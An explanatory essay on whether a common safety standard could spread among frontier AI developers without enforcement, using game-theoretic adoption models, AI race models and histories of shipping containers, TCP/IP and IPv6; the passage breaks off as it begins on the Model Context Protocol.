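# How a common safety standard could spread among AI developers, and what past technology standards show

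## What a common safety standard is, and what "without enforcement" means

A standard is a published specification for a product, test or process that several organisations can follow. For example, one standard sets the dimensions of shipping containers, and another sets how laptops connect to wireless networks. A safety standard is meant to reduce harm, including harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Researchers worry about harms from artificial intelligence (AI) that range from biased decisions and help with cyberattacks to threats to human life as a whole. A handful of competing companies build the most capable AI systems. No authority can order all of them to build safely, and a company that takes costly precautions may fall behind a rival that skips them. It is not known whether these companies could still come to share one safety standard, or even one safe design, and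 most of the evidence comes from older technologies.

Standards bodies use the word "standard" more narrowly. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's national standards body (HZN), formally defines a standard as a document that rests on consensus and has the approval of a recognised body. This definition excludes the popular product that everyone copies and the rulebook that one company writes for itself and others imitate, both of which matter in AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also has a looser definition, which is the useful one for AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) quotes it as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something".

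### Where standards come from

Some standards begin as a market leader's product. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe firms that follow a dominant supplier or a large customer, and firms that fight "standards wars", each hoping that buyers will settle on its own design. Sony, for instance, built a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation console to promote that disc format over HD-DVD. AI already has such standards. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, counts software libraries such as PyTorch, which programmers use to build and train models, as standards because they guide how people work, even though they spread through the market rather than a committee.

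Committees write many more standards. GAO's *A More Active Role in Voluntary Standards Development Should Be Considered* (2012), a review by the auditing office of the US Congress, put the number of US organisations that develop standards at more than 700. Manufacturers, testing laboratories, consumer groups and officials negotiate a text until they reach consensus, which, as Cihon notes, does not require unanimity. The process is slow. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

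Governments supply the rest, either by writing a text themselves or by citing one that a committee wrote. A voluntary standard becomes a technical regulation once a regulator refers to it, according to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*. Writing a rule from scratch can take far longer than negotiating a voluntary standard. A legal expert told GAO that a US rule on cigarette lighters took ten years from the decision to act until the final text, and in 2012 the regulator was still considering a rule on flammable furniture that it had taken up in 1972. Citing a text that an industry already uses saves much of that work, which is one reason committee standards so often become part of the law.

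### Compatibility standards and safety standards

A compatibility standard is one whose main benefit is that different makers' products work together. For example, a manufacturer that cuts an odd thread on its bolts loses sales because they don't fit other makers' nuts, so no inspector is needed to enforce the standard thread. Firms may disagree strongly over whose design to adopt, but once they have settled on one, each has its own reasons to stick to it. Cihon concludes that such a standard may need an institution to set it up, but not to keep it going.

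Smoke alarms are an example of the other kind. In the United States, a voluntary safety standard covers them. An alarm with a cheaper sensor still fits on the ceiling and looks like the others, and the buyer may discover the difference only in a fire. So the agreement removes the bolt maker's incentive to cut corners, but not the alarm maker's.

A smoke alarm protects the household that bought it, but a factory that pollutes saves money while other people breathe the smoke. Cihon puts standards against this kind of harm in a separate class, "enforced standards", because each firm gains by ignoring the rule while the others follow it. Most of what people want from an AI safety standard belongs in this class, since the victims of a cyberattack may not be customers of the company whose model the attacker used. The spread of Wi-Fi or the shipping container is therefore weaker evidence about AI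 safety standards than it may seem.

*You Can Help*, a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), explains that competitors work on safety standards together because a good safety record makes consumers trust the whole industry. But a firm can benefit from that trust while quietly doing less than the rest, so this shared motive does more to get a standard written than to get it followed.

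### Adoption and compliance

Adopting a standard means saying that one follows it, while compliance means actually following it. When GAO tried to establish how far manufacturers complied with voluntary safety standards, it found that nobody routinely tracked compliance. Industry representatives and consumer groups said that compliance was generally high, and some of them put it at up to 90 percent for certain standards, but that figure is an impression and comes partly from people with a stake in the answer. The CPSC, which oversees these products, had run no formal programme to test for conformity since 2002.

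The same experts said noncompliance occurs with goods that are cheap, sold online or through unconventional shops, produced by very many makers, or made mostly overseas. Their usual example was inexpensive imported cigarette lighters.

Certification is the usual way to check whether a company follows the standard it claims to follow. An outside body audits the product or the company and issues a certificate, which it can withdraw. Many firms instead certify themselves, and their claims go untested until a regulator or a whistleblower challenges them. Without an audit, a company's statement that it follows an AI safety standard is evidence only that it has adopted the standard, not that it complies with it.

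### Four grades of enforcement

People use "voluntary" and "without enforcement" loosely. Cihon counts a private auditor's certificate as enforcement, while others reserve the word for what the state can do. Asking what happens to a company that ignores the standard is more informative than asking whether the standard is voluntary.

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant collected 634 AI "soft law" programmes from 2001 to 2019, including principles, guidelines and private standards that governments cannot directly enforce. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 30 percent of them publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even an internal committee or a set of indicators could count as one. The collection predates today's leading models, so it cannot describe present practice, but it does show how readily organisations publish AI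 principles without stating how they will enforce or implement them. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, which discusses the same database, reports that the programmes that worked better were seen as legitimate and had some credible indirect means of enforcement.

A company may instead lose reputation, or fail to gain it. ISO 14001, a standard for how firms manage their effect on the environment, works largely this way. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, and the firm mainly gains a better reputation, notably with environmental regulators. By 2017 the standard had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries. Cihon, who gives these figures, grants that it has not solved the larger environmental problems. The figures suggest that reputation can get firms to spend a moderate sum on better management, but they are no reason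 to think it would get a company to give up its lead over a competitor.

Private penalties are stronger. A retailer can refuse to stock a product that lacks a certification mark, a multinational can write a standard into its suppliers' contracts, and an insurer can charge more to a firm that does not comply. GAO mentions specialty shops that would not sell gas fireplaces without proof that the glass front met a new standard. None of these parties is a state, but a manufacturer that cannot get its product into stores is under considerable pressure to comply, probably more than many fines would create.

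Lawsuits fall between private penalties and law. The plaintiff is private and a voluntary standard has no legal force of its own, but a court can order the maker of a product to pay damages. American courts generally accept a breach of a voluntary standard as relevant evidence that a product was defective or its maker negligent, though compliance alone does not usually clear the maker of liability.

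Finally, a law can make a standard mandatory, though it often comes late and adopts text that industry wrote. In 2008 Congress ordered the CPSC to turn the voluntary standards for toys, all-terrain vehicles and durable products for infants into mandatory ones. It also allowed the agency to declare a product a "substantial hazard" if it lacked a visible safety feature that a voluntary standard called for and most makers already provided. By 2012 the CPSC had used this power twice, against hair dryers without protection from electric shock in water and against children's outerwear with drawstrings. Customs officers could seize such goods at the port. Two legal experts told GAO that the power in effect makes a voluntary standard mandatory without the usual rulemaking.

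The threat of law matters even where no rule exists. Under amendments that Congress passed in 1981, the CPSC must defer to a voluntary standard, but only if the standard deals adequately with the hazard and substantial compliance is likely. An industry that stops following its own standard therefore risks a government rule. Some industries have asked for such a rule. American cigarette lighter makers petitioned the CPSC in 2001 to make their voluntary standard mandatory because so many importers ignored it.

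A "voluntary" standard for an ordinary household product may therefore be backed by retailers, juries and a regulator. Many standards called voluntary depend on private penalties or later became law, so we can learn little from their success about what companies do when a breach has no consequences.

### The companies that would have to agree

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In late 2026 the American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several Chinese companies are close behind, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi. Their best-known models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. All these companies compete for the same customers with similar services, and each stands to lose business, investment and staff if its models fall behind.

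California's SB 53 instead defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with a very large amount of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but a company that found a way to train an equally capable model with much less of it could fall outside the definition.

Compared with makers of consumer goods, this group is promising because its members are few and highly visible. But it has the weakness GAO's experts pointed to, because some members work in a country where authorities and customers may not care about the same certificate.

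### What an AI safety standard could specify

A common standard could cover at least four things, which differ in how much they would cost a developer and how easily an outsider could check them.

Standards for company procedures are the cheapest kind. A standard could specify who must approve a model's release, what risks the company must assess beforehand and how it reports accidents. Cihon observes that a process standard need not add costs each time a firm makes a new product, and even a thorough audit would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Procedures have also gone furthest towards becoming law. According to the bill digest at CalMatters, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, a practice that began with the companies' own frontier safety policies. The accords that American developers signed in 2026, by contrast,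 have no legal force. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes its approach as very light-touch and centred on transparency, so the content of the rules remains largely the company's choice. Anyone can read the published framework, but only people inside the company can see whether staff follow it when under pressure to release a model.

Tests are easier to verify. Developers could agree on how to measure whether a model can break into computer networks or give useful help to someone building a weapon, and an outsider with access to the model could then repeat the measurement. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses internally and has shown to no one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has listed shared methods of testing and evaluation among the AI topics that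 are urgent and ready for standardisation. Testing takes staff time and causes some delay. Accepting a threshold, the result at which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back, is a greater burden. A standard that specified the test but no threshold would produce comparable results without requiring anyone to act on them.

A standard for the design of the system would specify how developers build or train the model itself, so that, for example, it fails safely when something goes wrong. In January 2019, the engineers' association IEEE was drafting a standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, with procedures for measuring and certifying that property. How much a developer gives up by following such a standard depends on how the design affects performance. If the safe version is as capable as the unsafe one, the developer gives up little, but if it is noticeably slower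 or weaker, every customer gets a worse product. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an inspector would need the model's parameters and probably its training records, and even then might not be able to tell what the parameters do. The same US institute listed methods for interpreting and explaining AI systems among the topics that still need basic scientific work.

The last possibility is a standard for the pace of development, meaning how fast developers train more powerful models or how long they wait between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers would give up the most under this kind of standard, because they compete on time, and one that slowed down alone could permanently lose its position. Release dates are public, but an outsider who counts data centres can't tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. There is also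 little precedent in ordinary standards work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* uses a taxonomy with categories for terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and interfaces, and a limit on the pace of research fits none of them well. Cihon expected the incentive to follow a standard to weaken the further its subject was from an ordinary sale, and a limit on pace is about as far from one as a standard can get. He also thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community.

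## When a developer gains by adopting what its rivals adopt

Whether a developer follows a standard that nobody can force on it depends on what it gains and what it gives up, and both may change as rivals join. An inequality, the adoption condition, puts the two sides together. When n rivals have already adopted, a developer gains by adopting if

P + V(n) + S(n) ≥ C(n)

P is the private gain from adopting the standard, such as fewer failures in the developer's own products, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. V(n) is the compatibility benefit of using the same standard as n other developers. S(n) is the penalty the developer avoids by adopting, such as losing a contract. C(n) is the money, performance and time the developer gives up by adopting, including the ground it loses to rivals that have not adopted.

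*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what a company gives up by being careful. It pays for testing, better data and research into how its system could do harm. It may have to accept weaker performance, as when a self-driving car keeps to a lower speed, or turn down revenue from a product it thinks it shouldn't build. It also takes longer, which matters most if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage. How much the delay hurts a company depends heavily on its rivals. A test that delays a release by two months puts the company at little disadvantage if every other company runs it too.

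### All adopt or none adopt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five developers, P = 2.5, C = 6 − n, and there is no compatibility benefit or penalty. We can read the cost C as 2 for staff and computing, plus 1 for each rival that doesn't adopt the standard and takes customers from the developer that does.

| Rivals that have adopted | Safety cost | Net gain from adopting | Net gain if staying out brings a penalty of 3 |
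|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Without the penalty, a developer gains 0.5 by adopting the standard if its four rivals have all adopted it, but loses 3.5 if it adopts alone. Full adoption and no adoption are therefore both stable, because no developer gains by being the only one to switch. All five prefer full adoption. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The tipping point is four adopters, when the remaining developer gains by following.

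A penalty of 3 for staying out lowers the tipping point to one adopter. The first adopter still loses 0.5, so no developer gains by going first, but if one commits to the standard anyway, each of the others gains by following. A penalty of 2 would require two committed adopters, and a penalty of 1 would require three. With a penalty of 3.5, the first developer no longer loses by adopting. Once all five have adopted, the penalty can be removed and they will still keep to the standard, because adopting is then worth 0.5 without it.

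Real developers differ, and the order in which they join can matter more than their average gain. If the cost is the same as before, there is no penalty, and the private gains are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the first developer adopts alone. This lowers the cost to 5 and brings in the second, and so on until all five have adopted. If the second developer's gain is 4.5 instead of 5, no one follows the first, because the cost is still 5 and every remaining developer would gain less than that. The standard stops at one adopter, although the average gain has fallen only from 4 to 3.9.

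A similar problem affects research practice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for how researchers document and check their claims about AI safety, and describes adopting it as a coordination problem in which whoever goes first is at a disadvantage. None of the ten papers in its pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the paper's central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence about the whole field, but they suggest that independent checking would start with few adopters, near the top row of the table, where adopters are at the greatest disadvantage. The code comes with a scoring scheme for conferences, funders and laboratories, and a conference that rejected low-scoring papers would be adding a penalty for not following the code.

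### All would gain, but none adopts

Now suppose a developer gives up 4 by adopting, gets 2 back and gives each of its four rivals a benefit of 1, perhaps because one company's accident damages public trust in all of them. If all five adopt, each gives up 4, gets 2 from its own adoption and 4 from its rivals', and ends up 2 better off than if none had adopted. But a developer benefits from its rivals' adoption whether or not it adopts, so that benefit doesn't appear in the adoption condition. The condition is 2 ≥ 4, which is false for every value of n, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and none of them adopts.

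In this case, a developer that commits to adopting first loses 2 and each rival gains 1. No rival has a new reason to follow, and there is no tipping point. A penalty of 2 on every developer that stays out would be enough to change the decision, but it would have to remain in place, because each developer would gain by dropping the standard once the penalty ended.

Repetition helps somewhat. Suppose the five developers face the same choice repeatedly, and all of them stop following the standard once anyone breaks it. A developer that breaks it gets 4 once and then nothing, while one that keeps to it gets 2 in every round, so keeping to it is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half. The threat works only if the others can see the breach, and if the breach does not give the developer such a large lead that it no longer cares what they do next. Askell and colleagues make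 the similar point that very rapid progress could turn a repeated game into something closer to a single round.

A compatibility standard is typically a coordination game, since V(n) grows as others join. A common format for reporting safety test results would probably be one too, because results are more useful to everyone when outsiders can compare them. A costly safeguard against harm to non-customers is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, as is a limit on the pace of development.

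But the subject of a standard doesn't determine which game it is. The first example could well describe a safety standard. Its developers are deterred mostly by the ground they would lose to non-adopters, and this loss disappears when everyone adopts. If the remaining burden is smaller than a developer's own gain from adopting, the standard can hold without enforcement. So Cihon's class of safety standards that need enforcement may be smaller than it looks, depending on how much of the burden comes from losing ground to rivals and how much the developer would bear anyway.

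### Why firms that want the same standard still wait

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) modelled the effect behind V(n), which economists call a network effect. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A computer is more useful when more people own the same kind, because programmers then write more software for it. In the model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to her by itself and v(y) is the extra value she places on a network she expects to have size y.

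Buyers have to guess the size of the network before they buy. If they expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which may make it dominant. The same costs and tastes can therefore lead to a market with one firm or with several.

Compatible products share one network, which helps a small firm more than a large one. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society. A joint standard requires every participant's consent, so if firms can't pay one another, they adopt it only if each firm's profit rises by more than its own cost. Suppose compatibility costs two firms 2 each and raises the small firm's profit by 7 but the large firm's by only 1. Together they would gain 4, but the large firm would refuse because it would lose 1. A payment of between 1 and 5 from the small firm would make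 the standard worthwhile for both.

With a safety standard, a leading developer might instead help its rivals. Giving away its testing software would lower their safety costs, and if adopting the standard is a coordination game, this may take the industry past the tipping point.

Katz and Shapiro also showed that, when compatibility is a fixed cost, any industry-wide standard that raises the firms' joint profit benefits society, but that firms will pass up some standards that would benefit society because customers keep part of the gain. This shortfall is probably larger for AI safety standards, since many of the people they protect pay the developers nothing.

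Firms can fail to adopt even a standard that all of them want, but not if they decide in turn, have the same interests and know each other's interests. Suppose the five developers in the coordination game decide one after another, in public, and cannot reverse their decisions. The fifth will adopt the standard if the other four have. The fourth knows this, so it will adopt if the first three have. By the same reasoning, the first developer adopts, confident that the rest will follow.

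The argument fails when developers aren't sure that their rivals are willing to adopt. Suppose each developer thinks that each rival is 90 percent likely to be willing, independently of the others. One refusal would make adoption a loss for everyone else, and the chance that all four rivals are willing is only about 66 percent. A developer that gains 0.5 if all join and loses 3.5 if it ends up alone needs to be at least 87.5 percent confident that all will join. So it waits, and the others wait for the same reason, even if all five are willing, an outcome economists call excess inertia.

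Askell and colleagues put the general rule in terms of four outcomes. Let a be a company's payoff when it and its rival both develop responsibly, b its payoff when it alone does, c when only the rival does, and d when neither does. If p is the probability it gives to the rival cooperating, it should cooperate when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Their five factors that favour cooperation follow from this. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other (a high p), joint cooperation is valuable (a high a), being let down is not too harmful (b is not too low), exploiting a cautious rival brings little benefit (a low c), and mutual carelessness is bad for everyone (a low d).

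A penalty for staying out can greatly reduce how confident a developer must be that its rivals will adopt. In the coordination game, a penalty of 3 lowers the required confidence from 87.5 to 12.5 percent, assuming for simplicity that either all four rivals join or none does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, no amount of confidence is enough, because a developer certain that all its rivals would adopt would still get 4 by staying out and 2 by joining them.

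A developer's announcements are also more credible in the coordination game, where it has little reason to lie about its plans because it wants to end up doing what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would like its rivals to adopt the standard regardless of its own plans, so they learn almost nothing from its promise.

### What the race models add

The examples so far treat adoption as a yes-or-no decision, but race models let a developer choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster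 at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e, so the cut brings in ε·s·e/μ. On the other side, the team now runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it wins, which are one in n, so the cut costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives

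s = μ/(e·n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80 percent. More rivals raise the danger because each team wins less often and therefore bears the consequences of its own carelessness less often, while a cut in safety improves its chances by as much as before. Halving the enmity makes two teams fully safe but leaves five teams with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

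In this model, disaster is usually more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If the two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a leader with a close rival takes very few precautions. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take these risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

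This complicates the case for safety standards that ask developers to publish how capable their models are, because the results could show a leader that a competitor is close behind. But the main model by Armstrong and colleagues includes no agreement between developers, so nobody needs the information to check that others are keeping one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) that has the opposite result. In that model, two firms try to hold back together, and hidden capabilities make their restraint harder to sustain. Publishing test results may therefore be harmful while developers are racing but necessary once they have agreed to stop.

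Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the pace of AI development as a race. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but slower progress gives safety research more time to accumulate. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three have at stake.

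Gan asks how much risk another month of delay must remove before developers accept it. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they accept it if it lowers the total hazard (the risk summed over the whole period) by at least 0.25 percent, the monthly rate at which they discount later income. Racing developers require a reduction of 8.3 percent. Each counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, which triples the required reduction from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The other 7.5 points arise because a month's delay gives two rivals an advantage in the contest for the prize. Racing developers therefore reject a month's delay unless it would cut the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points, whereas under the common rule they would accept one for a cut of about a quarter of a point.

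Racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while developers under the common rule take 69 months with a 6 percent chance. A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each gains by speeding up again. If one developer keeps to the slow pace whatever the others do, the other two lower their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would achieve by binding all three.

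Standards for safety effort do better than that in the model, but the race offsets part of the gain. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research, up from 50. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common pace, the chance would be 4 percent.

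These figures should be read as results of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption of the model. The model's common rule is also extreme, since it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, close to a halt. A rule that allows at most a year's delay leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

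The results also depend on the assumed level of danger. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though for less specific conditions than a race at full speed. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, which is still a large gain, but the contest accounts for less of the difference. The conclusion about pledges seems more reliable than any of the percentages, because it depends only on arriving early being valuable and on each developer ignoring some of the harm its speed does to others.

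### Whether unsafe products hurt their makers enough

One objection is that a company that sells dangerous products loses customers, gets sued and attracts regulators, so it has its own reasons to be careful. If so, P is large in the adoption condition. A reader made a related point about the model by Armstrong and colleagues in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Developers need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective in the real world, whereas in the model all safety measures slow a team down. If a standard mainly requires measures that also make products more reliable, the safety cost could be small or even negative.

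Askell and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that racing to market doesn't ruin safety in every industry. Drug companies also gain by being early, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for these companies' restraint is that regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for failures. The same pressures on AI companies are weaker. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is before they use it, and the developers may not be able to either. A company that is overconfident about its own system will invest too little in safety even if it would bear the whole loss from a failure.

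Many of the victims also wouldn't be customers, so they couldn't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. They could sue, but they couldn't recover more than the company owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster would cost the company nothing more.

The race models already include the harm to the maker. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that causes a disaster gets nothing, and in Gan's, a catastrophe wipes out the developer's entire stake. The developers still take large risks, because part of the loss falls on others and a cautious developer may lose to a careless one. So the reply is convincing for ordinary defects, which customers notice and can trace to a company, but much weaker for rare disasters.

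A better reason to doubt the race models is that being first may not be worth so much. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes, and they describe their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI do not last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that countries that give up safety rules for speed gain only a brief advantage. He also argues that such rules do not slow companies down much, partly because studies of environmental regulation have generally found small effects on competitiveness.

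Abiri writes about governments, but the argument applies to companies too. If a lead lasts only a few months, a developer that delays a release for testing gives up little in the long run. Gan's calculations are consistent with this. When a head start counts for half as much in the contest, the chance of catastrophe from racing falls from 75 to 49 percent. But a small gap also means that rivals are close, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival makes the leader cut safety. Which effect is larger depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. If customers switch easily to whichever model is best, it may be worth one quarter of strong sales. If the leader can use its model to build the next one faster, a short lead could grow, and a developer that delayed a release for testing would give up far more than past gaps suggest.

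The way out of a prisoner's dilemma is to change the payoffs. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a review by De Neufville and Baum that groups proposals for collective action on AI into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the AI community. Without a government to impose penalties, S has to come from customers and business partners or from the developers themselves. A developer can also try to lower C for its rivals, by sharing safety methods or by finding ones that reduce performance less. Lowering C has an advantage over penalties because it works without monitoring. Once C falls below the private gain, each developer adopts in its own interest.

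## Standards that spread because products had to work together

Once enough firms use a compatibility standard, the benefit of joining, V(n), can exceed the cost even if no one penalizes firms that stay out. Shipping containers, the internet's protocols and a recent standard for connecting AI models to software all spread largely this way. Each needed something else to attract its first adopters, when V(n) was close to zero.

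### The shipping container

The first modern containers sailed from Newark to Houston in 1956 on a ship belonging to the trucking magnate Malcom McLean, who later renamed his shipping line Sea-Land. McLean's boxes were 35 feet long because that was the longest trailer Pennsylvania allowed on its highways, according to the encyclopedia article *Intermodal container*. His rival Matson used 24-foot boxes, and European and Japanese lines used their own sizes. A factory that packed its goods into one line's boxes had to wait for space on that line's ships and could send them only to ports the line served.

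A shipping line that switched to a rival's container size would have had to replace its containers and rebuild its ships, and would have gained little unless ports, railways and other lines switched too. American transport companies began discussing a common size in 1958 at the urging of the US Navy, which feared having to supply troops overseas with incompatible ships and containers. ISO soon took up the matter. According to Banboring's *The Origin And Development Of Containers (IV)*, a history on a supplier's blog, ISO agreed in 1964 on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, but also on a European railway size and two short American ones. Because ISO accepted so many sizes, much of the disagreement remained.

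Containers needed common corner fittings as well as a common length, because a crane lifts a container by the steel fittings at its corners, and a crane built for one kind may be unable to grip another. McLean's engineer Keith Tantlinger had designed a corner fitting and a lock that let crews move containers quickly between ships, trucks and trains, and McLean's company held the patents. Shipping industry leaders treated McLean as an outsider, and he took no part in the talks. After years of fruitless bargaining, the negotiators turned to him, and he let everyone use the patents for free. ANSI (2011), the US national standards body, records that ISO approved a version of the design in June 1967. It quotes the chair of ISO's container committee, who said that ISO could not have developed its own design if McLean's company had kept the patent.

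McLean gave up royalties, and Invention & Technology's *Evolution of a Box* notes that Sea-Land also had to convert a number of its ships because ISO's sizes left out the 35-foot container. But by the end of the 1960s Sea-Land had 27,000 containers and 36 container ships serving 30 ports, and in 1969 the R. J. Reynolds Company bought it for $530 million. Sea-Land probably gained more from a small share of a worldwide network than it would have from full control of its own.

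The historian Levinson (2018), in *Setting the standard*, writes that the agreement finally allowed shipping lines to invest in ships that carried only containers. Orszag, in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization*, a discussion of Levinson's book *The Box*, gives much of the credit to the Vietnam War. The US military awarded Sea-Land a large contract in 1967, and the 20-foot container that the military preferred became the norm. If this is right, one very large customer settled a choice that the committee had left open. Nobody has had to enforce the choice since, because a shipping line that used an odd size would struggle to find cranes, trucks and railway wagons to handle its containers. Almost all ordinary containers today are 20 or 40 feet long.

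### TCP/IP against OSI

In computer networking, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) had most of the official backing but lost to TCP/IP, the set of rules by which computers exchange data on the internet. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn described the basis of TCP/IP in 1973. A few years later, representatives of the computer industry and others planned OSI as a comprehensive alternative, as Russell (2013) recounts in *The Internet That Wasn't*. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) reports that almost every country's government favoured OSI and opposed the internet, which they saw as non-standard American technology.

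OSI's designers wrote the specifications before the software. The protocols were complex and hard to implement, and long delays followed. Meanwhile, TCP/IP came free with BSD Unix, the operating system that universities and research laboratories favoured in the 1980s. Hardly anyone used OSI, but a university that installed TCP/IP could join networks that already had users, such as the ARPANET, funded by the US Defense Department, or the NSFNET, funded by the National Science Foundation.

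In *Fwd*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, the network engineer Chiappa (2013) calls Russell's account fairly accurate but thinks it dwells too much on the standards process. He considers TCP/IP's head start in users a major reason for OSI's failure. The adoption condition shows why a head start matters. Suppose that TCP/IP connects 1,000 organisations and OSI connects 50, and that a newcomer values each one it can reach at 1. OSI would have to be better or cheaper by more than 950 to win the newcomer over, and every newcomer that chooses TCP/IP widens the gap. The two explanations are compatible, since OSI's slow committee process gave TCP/IP time to gain users.

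Despite TCP/IP's head start, OSI's addressing protocol, CLNP, was a candidate to replace the internet's own, which by 1992 was on course to run out of addresses. Crocker (2013), in *Fwd*, a reply on the same mailing list, recalls that CLNP had a reasonable chance. Then the Internet Architecture Board selected it before the engineers had finished comparing the candidates, and their frustration with how the board used its authority peaked. Crocker sat on the group that managed the internet's standards process, so this is a participant's view, but it suggests that users of TCP/IP might have accepted a piece of OSI if they had chosen it themselves.

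TCP/IP spread with government help, since its first users were on American research networks built with public money. Most other governments endorsed OSI, but their endorsement did not provide existing users for new adopters to connect to.

### Why IPv6 took so long

The engineers eventually chose a different replacement, IPv6, which dates from 1998. It offers 2^128 addresses, compared with about 4.3 billion under the older IPv4. Ford of the Internet Society reports that the share of users who reach Google over IPv6 first passed half, at 50.10 percent, on 28 March 2026. Reaching that share took 28 years, even though almost every network engineer agreed that the internet would need the standard.

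IPv6 had a low V(n) for early adopters. A computer that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4, so early networks had to pay to run both, and IPv6 let them reach hardly anyone they couldn't already reach with IPv4. ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends*, which summarises press reports, adds that IPv6 had few attractive new features and that network operators stretched the supply of IPv4 addresses by letting many devices share one. The shortage that should have pushed operators to switch therefore arrived late and hurt some of them much more than others.

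One half is a high estimate. The same summary gives 40.1 percent from the network company Cloudflare and 43.13 percent from APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, the engineer Bush (2026) objects that Google's number reflects people watching videos, and puts the share at about 10 percent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. These figures measure different things, but they all show slow progress for a compatibility standard with no serious opponents.

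### The Model Context Protocol

AI developers already share at least one compatibility standard. An AI model that books meetings or searches a company's files has to connect to calendars and databases, and each combination of model and service used to need its own connector. Without a common protocol, programmers would have to write 500 connectors to make five AI products work with 100 services. With one, each product and each service needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 105 implementations.

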